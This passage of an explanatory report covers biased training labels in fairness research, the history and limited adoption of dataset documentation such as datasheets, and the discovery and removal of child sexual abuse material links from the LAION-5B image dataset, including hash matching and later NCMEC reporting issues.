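EO = Pr(predicted positive | advantaged, truly positive) − Pr(predicted positive | disadvantaged, truly positive)

A gap of 20 percentage points could mean that the model finds 80% of the sick people in one group and 60% in the other. The table gives the gap for four of the datasets.

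| Prediction, and the disadvantaged group | Undamaged data | Whole group removed | A fifth of positive labels changed | All positive labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income, women | 8 | 21 | 21 | 55 |
| Disease on chest X-rays, women | 1 | 6 | 9 | 48 |
| Skin tumours, people with very dark skin | 9 | 11 | 16 | 28 |
| Employment, people who are not white | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 |

In the income data, changing a fifth of women's positive labels did as much damage as removing every woman from the training data. Removing the whole group widened the gap significantly in only two of the eight comparisons. One of the eight reused the income data with marital status as the group.

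Wrong labels did the most damage where the other inputs revealed a person's group. Ceccon and colleagues call such inputs "proxies", which are different from proxy labels. A model can apply a group's faulty labels to that group only if it can tell who belongs to it. In the income and X-ray data, a model could guess a person's sex almost perfectly. In the employment data, it could guess ethnicity only moderately well, and wrong labels did little harm. Similarly, leaving out race could not protect patients like Brenda because the software could still use their past spending.

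Ceccon and colleagues also argue that when labels are slightly biased, leaving a disadvantaged group out of training may be better for its members than including it. The evidence is weak. When a fifth of the positive labels were changed, leaving the group out narrowed the gap in six of the eight comparisons, but in nearly all of them the change was no bigger than the variation between repeated runs.

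The main finding is stronger, but it comes from artificially damaging a few datasets. A model trained mostly on men can predict women's incomes if education and working hours affect both in similar ways, but this may not hold for faces or medical images. The skin-disease result suggests that it sometimes does, although targeted data improved X-ray classifiers, which suggests that there are exceptions. Ceccon and colleagues warn against using their results to justify neglecting inclusion. They recommend that developers save scarce, well-labelled data from disadvantaged groups for testing, since testing can't reveal faulty labels in the training set if the test set has the same faults.

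### Repairs and standards since 2019

Obermeyer and colleagues planned to work unpaid with the maker on a better label, which they hoped to include in a future version of the product. Their study appeared before any such release, so the 84% reduction comes from a test on stored records and does not measure whether more Black patients got a nurse.

The 2026 review *Advancing health equity in proactive health management* notes that researchers still often use spending or the number of visits to measure health. It also describes a related problem in the United Kingdom, where doctors used kidney-function formulas that included a correction for ethnicity. Critics questioned the correction because it could change which Black patients qualified for specialist care or a transplant.

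*Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) presents the STANDING Together recommendations, which aim to prevent such faults by setting standards for how people describe and use health data. The paper cites the cost algorithm as its first example of bias. More than 350 people from 58 countries contributed to the recommendations. In repeated rounds of voting, 194 of them commented on draft items, and a meeting of 26 people settled the final 29 recommendations. Eighteen are for people who create datasets and 11 are for people who use them.

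Several of the recommendations apply to the cost label, including that dataset creators should identify groups whose health suffers because of how society treats them, and explain why data is missing more often for some groups. Alderman and colleagues give the example of people who can't afford to travel to appointments, which is one reason Brenda's costs were low. The algorithm's maker and its customers already knew that the label was cost, but they needed a warning that cost understates some patients' needs.

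The recommendations are voluntary unless a funder or regulator requires them, and older forms of documentation only partly cover them. Heinke, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset documentation for responsible AI*, broke the recommendations for creators into 51 pieces of information and checked five existing templates against them. The Healthsheet, a list of questions written for health datasets, covered the most, with 29 of the 51. None of the five covered bias introduced by labelling, which was the fault in the algorithm trained on cost.

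Few people who create health datasets use these templates. Heinke and colleagues searched published papers and the code-sharing site GitHub and found 18 completed documents for health datasets, only two of them Healthsheets. They may have missed documents that companies keep private, and they searched in 2024, before the final recommendations came out, so the count doesn't measure the recommendations' effect. One obstacle is the work involved. When members of the team wrote a Healthsheet for a diabetes dataset, it took more than 15 people over two months. Heinke and colleagues want funders, journals and data repositories to issue clear guidelines, and developers to build tools that make the documents easier to write.

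## What Datasheets for Datasets ask and what they change

The Healthsheet adapts a more general form, the datasheet, to health data. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed that whoever makes a dataset should publish a document with it that answers a fixed list of questions, such as who paid for the data, whom it leaves out and whether the people in it agreed to its collection. As an example of what can go wrong, the paper uses the error rates from *Gender Shades*, which Timnit Gebru had just published with Joy Buolamwini. A draft of the proposal circulated in March 2018, and the final version appeared in 2021. Many people have since adopted or adapted the form, but few have tested whether it changes how anyone builds or uses an AI system.

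### The comparison with electronic components

Gebru and colleagues took the idea from electronics, where manufacturers publish a datasheet for every component. A capacitor's datasheet gives its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Engineers need these details because capacitors that are identical in theory can behave differently in a real circuit, and a small difference may disrupt the whole device. Similarly, faults in a dataset tend to appear in the behaviour of a model trained on it. A developer who downloads thousands of face photographs is unlikely to notice who is missing from them.

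The comparison with electronic components is weaker for testing. Component makers measure their products against international standards, which close to 20,000 experts help to write. No such standards existed for datasets, and Gebru and colleagues do not offer the datasheet as proof of what a dataset contains or of whether its labels measure the right thing. An engineer can check a capacitor with a meter, but someone who receives a dataset can rarely check whether the people in it gave their consent. The value of a dataset's datasheet therefore depends on the honesty and knowledge of whoever wrote it.

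Gebru and colleagues revised their questions for about a year. They wrote trial datasheets for Labeled Faces in the Wild and for a set of film reviews, then gave the questions to product teams at two large US technology companies. The teams tended to avoid questions about law and ethics when these had their own section, so the researchers spread them through the rest of the form. They also reworded questions that people could answer with just yes or no. On the advice of lawyers, they stopped asking whether a dataset complied with regulations and instead asked for facts that would help a reader judge this.

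The January 2020 draft has more than 50 questions in seven groups that follow a dataset's lifecycle: motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing (including cleaning and labelling), uses, distribution and maintenance. More than half the questions are about composition and collection.

A datasheet is meant to make a dataset's creators think about the consequences of their choices and to help other people choose a suitable dataset and use it properly. Gebru and colleagues want creators to read all the questions before collecting any data, while they can still change their plans. They oppose automating the answers because creators would then no longer have to think the questions through. This thinking can benefit creators even if nobody else reads the datasheet. A datasheet can also help people who use an old dataset, as long as someone wrote down what they need to know.

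### A datasheet for an invented dataset

Suppose a city council wants software that picks out urgent calls to its housing repairs line. Its staff put together 30,000 recorded calls and label a call "urgent" if a repair crew visited within a day. The council also plans to share the recordings with other cities. The table shows part of a datasheet for this dataset, with the questions shortened.

| Group | Question | The council's answer | Harm the answer could prevent |
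|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation | For what purpose did you create the dataset? | To move urgent repair calls to the front of the queue | A fire service trains on it, and the software misses emergencies that never come up in repair calls |
| Composition | Is the sample representative? | No. It has only calls in English, and no reports that tenants made in person | Another city relies on the software for callers who speak other languages |
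| Composition | What is the label? | Whether a crew came within a day. The north of the city has half as many crews as the south | The software learns that a leak in the north is less urgent |
| Collection | Did the people consent? | They heard that the council records calls for staff training. The message did not mention software | A company builds a product from the voices of people who never agreed to it |
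| Preprocessing | What did you clean or remove? | Names and addresses from the transcripts, but not from the audio | A researcher assumes the recordings are anonymous and posts them online |
| Uses | What should nobody use it for? | Screening tenants | A landlord turns a family away because they often reported repairs |
| Distribution | Under what licence? | Public housing bodies only. The same terms cover models trained on the data | A firm sells a model trained on the calls, assuming the licence covers only the recordings |
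| Maintenance | How long will you keep the data? | Three years. The council will then ask everyone who has a copy to delete it | Copies circulate for years after the council has deleted its own |

The benefit of each answer depends on when someone reads the question and what they can do about it. If the council's staff read the question about consent before they start recording, they can change the message and let callers opt out, but afterwards they can only admit that they didn't ask. Another city's engineers who read about the label might replace it with a plumber's judgement, on arrival, of how serious the fault was. If they have no money for that, they may use the label anyway.

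The answer about the label also goes beyond what the question requires. The question requires only a description, so "whether a crew came within a day" would have been a complete answer. The remark about the north of the city, which would warn other users, is there because someone at the council had already noticed the problem. The maker of the health-care algorithm could have given an equally complete answer, "total medical cost", without any such warning. A later question asks whether anything about a dataset's composition or labelling could lead to unfair treatment, but a maker who hasn't thought of the problem will leave it out.

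Gebru and colleagues acknowledge that creators can't anticipate every use or misuse. Finding bias often requires demographic information that creators lack, sometimes because collecting it would invade people's privacy. The council doesn't record callers' ethnicity, so it can't tell whether the label is biased against some ethnic groups.

Creators also have a reason to be vague. Gebru and colleagues warn that a datasheet may expose an organisation to legal risk. Lawyers would often most like to shorten the answers that are most useful to outsiders. The council's answer about consent, for example, could help a caller sue the council.

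### Data statements, nutrition labels and data cards

Other researchers have proposed shorter or more specialised forms. Data statements, by Emily Bender and Batya Friedman, are for language datasets and can record details such as the native language and social background of the people who labelled the text. The Dataset Nutrition Label, by Sarah Holland and colleagues, is more like a food label. It combines brief facts with statistics, such as how many values are missing and which columns are correlated, so that an analyst can judge a dataset quickly. According to *Symphony* (2022), the label's charts show only simple summaries and no examples from the data. Google developed data cards, a lighter version of the datasheet, for its own teams and for public datasets. For the repair calls, a data statement would describe the callers' accents, a nutrition label might show that urgent calls are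 rarer in the north, and a data card would give a product manager the main facts on a page or two. None of these forms has a built-in link to the data, so if the council deletes 500 calls, the document will be wrong until someone edits it.

### Tests with engineers

Karen Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, tested whether datasheets help the people who receive a dataset. She gave machine-learning engineers a face-recognition task that raised ethical problems and a sample of unfamiliar training data, and gave some of them a datasheet as well. She asked them to think aloud as they worked, at their own workplaces and with their usual software. According to course slides by Pritish Mishra, the study had 23 participants, and all but one of those who received a datasheet opened it.

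Boyd distinguished between noticing that a technical task has an ethical side, working out the details of the problem, and deciding what to do. Engineers with a datasheet mentioned ethical problems earlier and more often than those without one. They also relied on it heavily when working out the details.

The comparison group makes this better evidence than most on documentation, but the study was small enough that a few unusually talkative people could have affected the result. The datasheet also mentioned matters such as consent, which may have been enough to make people talk about them. Engineers at work may be less likely to raise concerns than those thinking aloud for a researcher, who have time to do so and risk nothing, because they may have a deadline and a manager who wants the model finished. Boyd's main results concern what the engineers noticed and understood, so they don't show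 that a datasheet would have led anyone to build a fairer system.

Winecoff and Bogen (2024), in *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, compared 37 proposed forms of AI documentation with 22 papers that contained evidence about their use. They found that organisations often give staff too little time or reward for documentation, and that even people who recognise an ethical problem may be unable to act on it. An engineer who learns from a datasheet that nobody asked the callers' permission may not have the authority to reject the data.

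In *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*, Heger, Marquis and colleagues (2022) interviewed 14 practitioners at one large technology company and had them answer questions from the datasheet form about data they worked with. The participants had trouble seeing how the questions related to possible harms, and they struggled to provide the information that someone unfamiliar with the data would need. They wanted documentation built into the databases and analysis tools they already used.

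These interviews are evidence against the idea that the questions alone will make people reflect. Someone can answer the question about consent as routinely as a question about file size. The finding is more credible because two of the interviewers, Hanna Wallach and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan, had helped write the original proposal and had little reason to look for faults in it. Still, the study covered 14 people at one firm, and a company that trained its staff or gave them examples of harmful datasets might get better results.

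People can also write datasheets for datasets they did not create. Jack Bandy and Nicholas Vincent wrote one for BookCorpus, a collection of books that developers had used to train language models. According to *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023), Bandy and Vincent found copyright problems, duplicated material and biases that the dataset's documentation did not mention. They used the questions as an audit checklist and had no stake in making the dataset look good.

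None of these studies measured harm. Boyd recorded what engineers said, Heger and colleagues recorded what practitioners found difficult, and the BookCorpus datasheet listed faults. In *From Reflection to Repair*, Reynolds-Cuéllar, Wong-Villacres and colleagues (2026) reviewed 59 publications on dataset documentation, from a search that ended in early 2025. They found evidence that a few forms make people reflect, but they describe no study that followed a documented dataset into a product and checked whether the product treated people better.

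Such a study would be difficult to design because teams that write good datasheets probably also take more care over everything else, so simply comparing products built on documented and undocumented data would be misleading. Researchers could instead give several teams the same flawed dataset, attach a datasheet to only some of the copies, and compare the finished models' error rates for each group of people. This would extend Boyd's method from what engineers say to what they build, but it still wouldn't measure effects on people's lives.

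### How many datasets have documentation

Most of the evidence on adoption comes from places where people publish datasets openly. On Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and datasets, uploaders can describe a dataset on a page called a dataset card. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* examined 321 cards from July 2022, when the site had 6,758 datasets, and found that ethical considerations were among the subjects uploaders covered least. Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues describe a later analysis by Yang and colleagues with similar results. Most popular datasets had completed cards, but the vast majority of all datasets did not. Uploaders wrote far more about the data's structure than about its social or ethical context, which they often left blank.

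This is less bad for users than it sounds, since people mostly download the popular datasets. But the parts that uploaders leave blank are the ones that would warn users about harm. The council's card would probably list the recordings' length and format but leave out the message that callers heard.

Documentation is more common at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference that has a track for datasets and requires authors to document them. Wu, Ajmani and colleagues (2024), in *A Systematic Review of NeurIPS Dataset Management Practices*, read 238 papers from the track, including every dataset paper from 2021 and 2022 and a random sample of 80 of the 193 published in 2023. They found datasheets with 48% of the papers in 2021, 62% in 2022 and 53% in 2023. The true figures may be higher, because some authors may have posted a datasheet on a website instead of submitting it with the paper.

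Some papers had a datasheet but no reasoning about possible harms. Wu and colleagues also looked for any reasoning about ethics, harms or wider effects in each paper or the material submitted with it, and found it in 96 papers (40%). The yearly percentages imply that about 130 papers had a datasheet, so at least 30 of those datasheets must have contained nothing that the reviewers counted as such reasoning. This agrees with what Heger and colleagues heard from practitioners.

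Details that would help protect people were often missing too. Of the 41 papers that used crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, 13 did not name the website that recruited them, so readers could not find out about their working conditions. More than half of the 238 papers reused data that someone else had collected, and many of these gave too little detail about how the original data had been filtered. Researchers who reuse data can't easily document choices that an earlier team never wrote down.

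Even good documentation may not be enough for people building a product. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) cites a study of 45 practitioners at 28 organisations, which found that documentation was one of the biggest challenges in deploying machine learning. Documents for public datasets were "never sufficient for model teams to understand the data". Peng, Heyn and Horkoff (2025), in *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements*, were more positive. They looked for high-quality examples and analysed ten datasheets and ten similar documents for models, which contained a good deal of information that software engineers could use, though the level of detail was inconsistent and some of the text was repetitive.

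### Missing and mistaken licences

Licences are a good test of documentation because they are short, they can have legal consequences, and outsiders can often check them. In an audit published in 2023, the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers led by Shayne Longpre, traced the origins and licences of more than 1,800 text datasets. Comparing its results with the licences listed on popular hosting sites, the group found omission rates above 70% and error rates above 50%. A developer who carefully followed a licence listed on one of those sites could therefore have broken the terms set by the dataset's creators.

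Authors at NeurIPS did better, though Wu, Longpre and colleagues found no licence for 36 of the 238 papers, or 15%. Most of the other authors put the licence in an appendix, some gave it in the paper's main text and a few gave it only on the website that held the data. Some used the MIT or Apache licences, which were written for software and may not suit a collection of other people's writing or photographs.

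A licence can also offer more rights than its author has. MineDojo collected videos, images and text about the game Minecraft from YouTube, Reddit and a fan-written encyclopedia, each with its own terms, and applied new licences to the combined datasets. Another team licensed one set of videos on the advice of a company's lawyers, but recognised that it could not do the same for the videos it had taken from YouTube. Readers can't tell from the final licence alone which of these approaches a team took.

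Some of these mistakes are easier to correct than a biased label, because a careful person can usually find the original terms, but they still harm people. If a photographer allows only non-commercial use and that condition is lost when someone copies the dataset, a company may sell a product trained on the pictures without knowing it needed permission.

### Four obstacles to wider use

Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues looked for explanations in the design of the forms. Of the 59 publications, 51 proposed a form or software for documenting data, and 31 of those appeared between 2022 and 2024. The researchers identified four patterns that may discourage people from using these templates.

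Designers disagree about what documentation is for. Some want creators to reflect, some want users to be able to inspect a dataset quickly, and others want to tidy up collections of files that nobody has described. Creators need open questions to reflect on, but users in a hurry need numbers, so a company that adopts a form designed for one purpose may find that it does little for the other.

Most of the forms are also general-purpose, so each team has to work out what a question means for its own data, such as X-rays or recorded calls. Forms for a single field avoid this problem, but they make it harder to compare datasets across fields. The designers rarely consulted the people who would fill in the forms. Of the 51 proposals, 30 did not mention involving users or other affected people, and only two described putting their suggestions into the design.

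The designers of these documentation forms seldom discussed how much work the forms require. People took between six and 24 hours to prepare a template for FactSheets, a form that IBM developed for AI services. Some answers are hard to find. One datasheet question is how much the crowd workers earned, and an engineer may not have access to those records. Other questions require the engineer to judge what might offend or endanger people in an unfamiliar community.

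Lastly, the designers of most proposals offered templates and examples and hoped that enthusiasts would fit the form into people's everyday work. In their 2020 draft, Gebru and colleagues had predicted that creators would probably write datasheets only if the task became part of their existing routines.

The review's evidence is indirect, because Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues read what designers had published and did not interview people who had declined to use the forms. They also had no access to companies' internal tools, some of which may work well. They conclude that researchers should stop producing new templates for now and persuade institutions to take responsibility for documentation instead of leaving it to individual engineers.

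The adoption figures give some support to this. About half the dataset papers at NeurIPS, which requires documentation, came with a datasheet, while most dataset cards on Hugging Face, where anyone can upload a dataset, were unfinished. NeurIPS authors differ from Hugging Face uploaders in many other ways, so the requirement may explain only part of the gap. A company could create a similar incentive internally. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that organisations require a datasheet before adding a training dataset to their registry of data that staff may use. Legislators in California and the European Union have made some disclosure about training data compulsory.

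### Why data work has low status

A rule requiring people to fill in a form can't make them do it well if their employers and colleagues don't value the work. For a 2021 paper, Nithya Sambasivan and colleagues at Google interviewed 53 AI practitioners in India, the United States, and East and West Africa who worked in areas where mistakes can be serious, such as health care. The paper's title quotes one of them: *"Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work"*. The practitioners described building models as the prestigious part of the job and collecting and cleaning data as a chore.

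Sambasivan and colleagues use the term "data cascades" for problems that start with neglected data and grow as a project goes on. They found that 92% of the people they interviewed had experienced at least one. In the repairs line example, staff might spend an afternoon choosing the label. The model then does well in testing because the test calls use the same kind of label. A year after the council starts using the software, tenants in the north complain about long waits, and engineers spend months adjusting the model before anyone checks how many crews each district had.

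The delay helps explain why data work gets so little credit. Good data work prevents problems, and nobody can point to a prevented problem in a performance review. Failures caused by poor data work appear in the model, often after the people who prepared the data have moved to another project. But a better model gets a higher score, which its builders can publish or show to a manager straight away.

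Another disadvantage of documentation is that the people who do the work get little of the benefit. The council's staff would spend days on a datasheet that mainly helps other cities, and a frank one might embarrass them. Gebru and colleagues reply that a datasheet saves creators from answering the same questions repeatedly and lets them show that they take transparency seriously. These benefits matter to a team with many users but are small for a team that makes a dataset for a single project.

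Holstein and colleagues, whom both Gebru's and Reynolds-Cuéllar's teams cite, found that practitioners who want to make a product fairer usually look first at the training data. But developers of language models face particularly strong pressure to be less careful with data. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found that these developers mostly chose whatever gave them the most data at the lowest cost, and that careful documentation suffered as a result.

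### Why the form does not suit web-scale data

The largest datasets are too big for people to describe by hand, however much pay or prestige the work brings. Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that many developers use for pretraining, contains text from more than a billion pages. Spending one minute on each page would take more than 8,000 people a full year of work.

A developer can still write one datasheet for the whole archive. Several questions are easy to answer, such as who collected the pages, when, and with what software. The questions about people are much harder. Someone who gathered 30,000 calls can find out what the callers heard before the recording began, but someone who copied a billion pages doesn't know who wrote most of them or what each writer agreed to. Gebru and colleagues recognise that many creators assemble datasets from websites and cannot ask for consent or demographic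 details. For these creators an honest answer is often "probably" or "unknown", as it was for CommonPool's curators, which doesn't help anyone find the sensitive items.

Software can fill some of the gap. Of the 51 proposals in the 2026 review, 17 combine human answers with automatic ones and nine are fully automatic. One program extracts the main facts from an existing document about a dataset in about a minute. Programs can also count languages, find duplicates and estimate how much of a collection comes from each website, even when the collection is too large for a person to check. These facts would help users, but they don't prompt creators to reflect in the way Gebru and colleagues wanted, and a program can't tell from a web page whether its author would have agreed to its use. Automation also hides some choices. One automatic system for organising datasets excluded those its designers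 considered uninteresting, and a user who relied on it would not know what it had left out.

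## Child abuse images in LAION-5B

David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied online abuse, found links to child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in LAION-5B, a web-scale dataset used to train popular image generators. He published the finding in December 2023 as *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*. LAION, the non-profit organisation that made the dataset, withdrew it just before he published the report. It released a cleaned version eight months later, but this could not change the models that people had already trained and downloaded.

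### Billions of links and captions

LAION-5B, released in 2022, was a list of about 5.85 billion web addresses of images, each with a caption, but it did not include the images themselves. To train a model on it, a developer ran a program that downloaded whatever images were still at those addresses. LAION took the addresses from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, and wanted to give independent researchers the kind of training data that only large companies had. About 2.3 billion captions were in English and nearly as many were in other languages. The rest, such as names of products and places, belonged to no particular language.

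LAION chose what to keep with software. Its main filter checked whether a caption fitted its picture, using CLIP, a model made by OpenAI. CLIP turns the picture into a list of numbers u and the caption into a list of numbers v, and LAION calculated how closely they agreed:

similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

A CLIP score near 0 indicates no connection between an image and its caption. LAION kept English pairs that scored above 0.28 and other pairs that scored above 0.26. This removed many mismatched captions, but an illegal image with a matching caption could still pass the filter.

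LAION ran other filters to catch abuse images before publication. It also built a classifier that scored how likely each picture was to be pornographic or otherwise unsafe, and published the scores with the dataset. Users could leave out the high-scoring pictures, and safety researchers could study them. In its release note, LAION called the dataset "uncurated" and warned that even the safer subset might contain harmful content. One of its engineers had written in a public chat, quoted in 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online* (2024), that LAION had tried to remove abuse images but "there's no guarantee all of them are out".

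Stability AI, a London company, helped fund LAION-5B, and Stable Diffusion's developers trained the image generator on parts of the dataset. Google had trained the first version of its generator, Imagen, on an earlier, smaller LAION dataset. LAION said its datasets were for research, not commercial products.

### Matching images that researchers may not view

Thiel's investigation began in September 2023. He told Tech Policy Press' *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* that an outside party had reported a problem in the dataset to his group after failing to get anyone to act on it. Developers had been pointing out some of the images in online forums since April, according to Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023).

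Most US institutions, including Thiel's, cannot legally view CSAM even to confirm what it is, according to an article in the AI Incident Database. Researchers instead use hashes, short codes that a program calculates from files, much like fingerprints. Child-protection organisations keep lists of hashes for images they have already identified as abuse. Anyone with such a list can check a collection against it without viewing the images.

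There are two main types of hash, and the difference matters for what a search will miss. A cryptographic hash, such as MD5, depends on every bit of the file. If someone saves the picture at a slightly lower quality, the code changes completely, so this type finds only identical copies. A perceptual hash depends on what the picture looks like, so a resized copy gets nearly the same code. Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which Thiel used, works in this way. The program reports a match when the distance d between two codes is no greater than a chosen threshold t:

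d(h₁, h₂) ≤ t

A larger t catches more altered copies but also flags more innocent pictures. Neither type of hash can find an abuse image that no organisation has catalogued, so Thiel also searched for pictures that resembled the matches and ran classifiers over the data, then asked outside bodies to verify the candidates.

His team went through more than 32 million entries, about 0.5% of the dataset, according to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023). 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* reported that they found 3,226 suspected instances of CSAM, of which outside experts validated 1,008. The researchers sent the addresses to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearinghouse for such reports, and to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which runs Canada's hotline. According to the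 Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the images were already being removed when the group announced its findings.

The validated images made up about one in 5.8 million entries, but anyone who downloaded the whole collection would still have had illegal images on their computers. Thiel estimated that even a copy made in late 2023 would contain thousands of them. Some pictures also appeared repeatedly, which he thought could make a model more likely to reproduce the likenesses of particular victims.

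Thiel was more careful about the effect on models in general. An image generator can combine things it learned separately, so it may be able to depict abuse even if its training data contains no abuse images. He wrote that the illegal images probably had some influence beyond this, but did not necessarily change the output drastically. The size of that influence cannot be determined from the number of links.

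### The repair

LAION took down LAION-5B and the derived datasets it could reach, and asked everyone else to delete their copies or remove the suspected links. LAION (2023) also noted in its first statement that data-protection law required the immediate deletion of such images. It later complained that it had learned of the problem from a journalist one day before publication, although Stanford had known for weeks or months. Security researchers normally tell an organisation about a fault before they tell the press, so that it can act quickly. LAION had good reason to want more notice, but it had known since 2021 that its data might contain abuse images, and according to Thiel someone had already tried to get the problem fixed.

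LAION was able to clean the dataset because it had calculated a hash for each image in early 2023, to protect users from someone replacing a picture at a listed address with a malicious one. To find abuse images, LAION (2024) compared those hashes with hash lists from the Canadian Centre, Thiel and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that finds CSAM and works to have it taken down, so its staff never had to open a suspected link.

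| Source of the list | Hashes supplied | Matches in LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian Centre for Child Protection | 14 million | 1,129 |
| Internet Watch Foundation | 2.2 million | 18 |
| David Thiel | 3,114 | 1,714 |

LAION removed 2,236 links in all. The matches in the table add up to 2,861, so some links presumably matched more than one list.

LAION calls 2,236 a strict upper bound on the number of links to CSAM in the original dataset, and says about 1,228 of them were probably dead because Thiel had found only 1,008 live ones. Both claims are too strong. Thiel examined only a small part of the dataset, so some of the other links may have been live but outside the part he checked. The bound covers only images that the three sources had listed, and only files identical to the ones LAION had hashed. About 1,400 of Thiel's hashes matched nothing, possibly because the files at those addresses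 had changed slightly between early 2023 and his search. Still, LAION compared the whole dataset with more than 16 million hashes, which is good evidence against guesses that extrapolated Thiel's rate to all 5.85 billion entries.

LAION also deleted every entry that scored above 0.95 on its unsafe-content classifier and had suspicious words in its text. It chose this filter because nearly all the entries that matched the lists had very high classifier scores. The filter removed about 65 million entries, some of which may have been abuse images that the lists missed. LAION released the result in August 2024 as Re-LAION-5B-research. A stricter version, Re-LAION-5B-research-safe, leaves out about 176 million entries to remove most pornography as well. LAION says Re-LAION-5B contains about 5.5 billion pairs. Users must state their affiliation and agree to conditions before downloading it.

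Human Rights Watch had also reported 399 links to pictures of children that were not illegal but might reveal private information. LAION could confirm this for only some of the links but removed every one that matched.

Publishing the 2,236 removed links would have given offenders a directory of abuse images. LAION instead suggested that anyone with an old copy compare it with Re-LAION-5B and delete any entries missing from the new version. Tens of millions of entries are missing, nearly all of them legal, so the comparison does not reveal which ones led to CSAM. The method repairs old copies effectively, but only if their owners choose to use it.

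LAION concluded that the best available filters were not reliable enough on their own, and urged other organisations that collect web data to get hash lists from child-protection bodies. It also strongly advised against using the new datasets in commercial products, yet published them under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use. CommonPool's curators had made a similar choice.

### Models that no one can recall

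Deleting a link from LAION-5B does not change Stable Diffusion, because training has already adjusted the model's weights. To be sure of removing an image's influence, a developer would have to train a new model on clean data, and anyone with a copy of the old model could still use it.

Thiel's report recommended that developers retire models trained on LAION-5B and that hosts stop distributing them where feasible. Stable Diffusion 1.5 was the main concern. According to TRT World's *AI image-generators conceal dangerous content of child exploitation*, the Stanford group described an older version of Stable Diffusion as the most popular model for generating explicit imagery. It was already part of other applications, and Lloyd Richardson of the Canadian Centre said many people had it on their own computers. "We can't take that back," he said. Stability AI replied that it had not released that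 version and hosted only filtered ones.

PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) reports that Runway, a company that had worked with Stability AI, removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from the hosting site Hugging Face in 2024. This came months after Thiel's recommendation. Taking down a dataset does not remove the models trained on it, and researchers went on using models trained on the face dataset MS-Celeb-1M after Microsoft withdrew the images. Removing a model from a well-known site makes it harder to find and prevents people from downloading it there without knowing its history. Thorn, a child-safety charity, recommends such removals in Partnership on AI's *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials*. It also warns that an offender can adapt a model that a well-intentioned company built, so a clean dataset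 alone does not make an open-weight model safe.

### Amazon's reports without origins

Other companies now check their training data before using it. Amazon found suspected CSAM in 2025 and sent NCMEC more than a million reports, but no one could investigate them because they lacked provenance, the record of where the data came from and how it reached the dataset.

NCMEC began counting reports linked to generative AI in 2023. It received 4,700 that year, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025, of which 1.1 million came from Amazon's AI division. Amazon had scanned training data obtained from outside sources, including the public web, and removed the flagged material before training. In a Bloomberg investigation carried by NDTV Profit (2026), an Amazon spokesperson said the company did not have the details that would make a report useful.

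When a scan finds a known abuse image on a website, a report that includes the address lets NCMEC ask the host to remove the image and lets the police ask who uploaded it. A report without the address adds little to what the authorities already know, because the scan can match only images that have already been catalogued. Fallon McNulty, who runs NCMEC's reporting service, said that nothing could be done with Amazon's reports.

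Amazon said in Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data* that it had warned NCMEC in 2024 that the reports would lack this information. It had also set its scanner's threshold low enough to catch doubtful cases, and said that a high percentage of the matches were false. The number of reports is therefore a poor measure of how much abuse material was in the data. A company that scans less, or sets a stricter threshold, will report less even if its data is no cleaner. The law did not oblige Amazon to report where the images came from, but McNulty said that other companies had given more detail about this. Those companies sent more than 12,000 reports of CSAM in training data in 2025, according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops*.

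The missing information also misled the public. Companies that report to NCMEC can tick a box for generative AI, but according to a letter from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS), the box covers very different things. A report of an old photograph in training data looked the same as a report of a newly generated image, so many people concluded that AI-generated abuse images had multiplied. According to Techdirt, nearly 80% of the reports with that box ticked in the first half of 2025 involved no AI-generated CSAM. Stanford CIS argues that NCMEC should redesign the form, because a clearer one might have prevented months of confusion.

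LAION-5B had worse contents than a dataset that Amazon had already scanned and cleaned, but its images could be traced because every entry was a web address. Thiel could tell the child-protection organisations where each picture was, and they could try to remove it at its source. Because the dataset was public, he could also examine it without anyone's permission. Most commercial training sets are private, so outsiders can't tell whether they are any cleaner. A company that recorded each image's address and collection date could keep its images traceable without publishing its data.

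### Whether filtering stops new abuse images

The number of AI-generated abuse images is still rising, even though the reports to NCMEC exaggerated it. IWF (2026) found more of them in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. The counts were 6,310 and just over 4,500 images that met the legal definition of CSAM, according to the Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026). Both figures leave out videos. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reported a 2025 total of 8,029 with videos included. These counts depend partly on where the analysts looked, and they don't show which models produced the images. Children's own reports also rose. Report Remove, a service for children whose intimate images are online, had already received 420 reports in 2026 of pictures that the child believed were faked or manipulated, against 397 in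 all of 2025.

Removing known abuse images from training data can't solve this problem if a generator can produce new ones by combining what it learned from legal images. Some people have therefore proposed removing every picture of a child. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025), a study led by Ana-Maria Creţu of the German research centre CISPA, tested this proposal.

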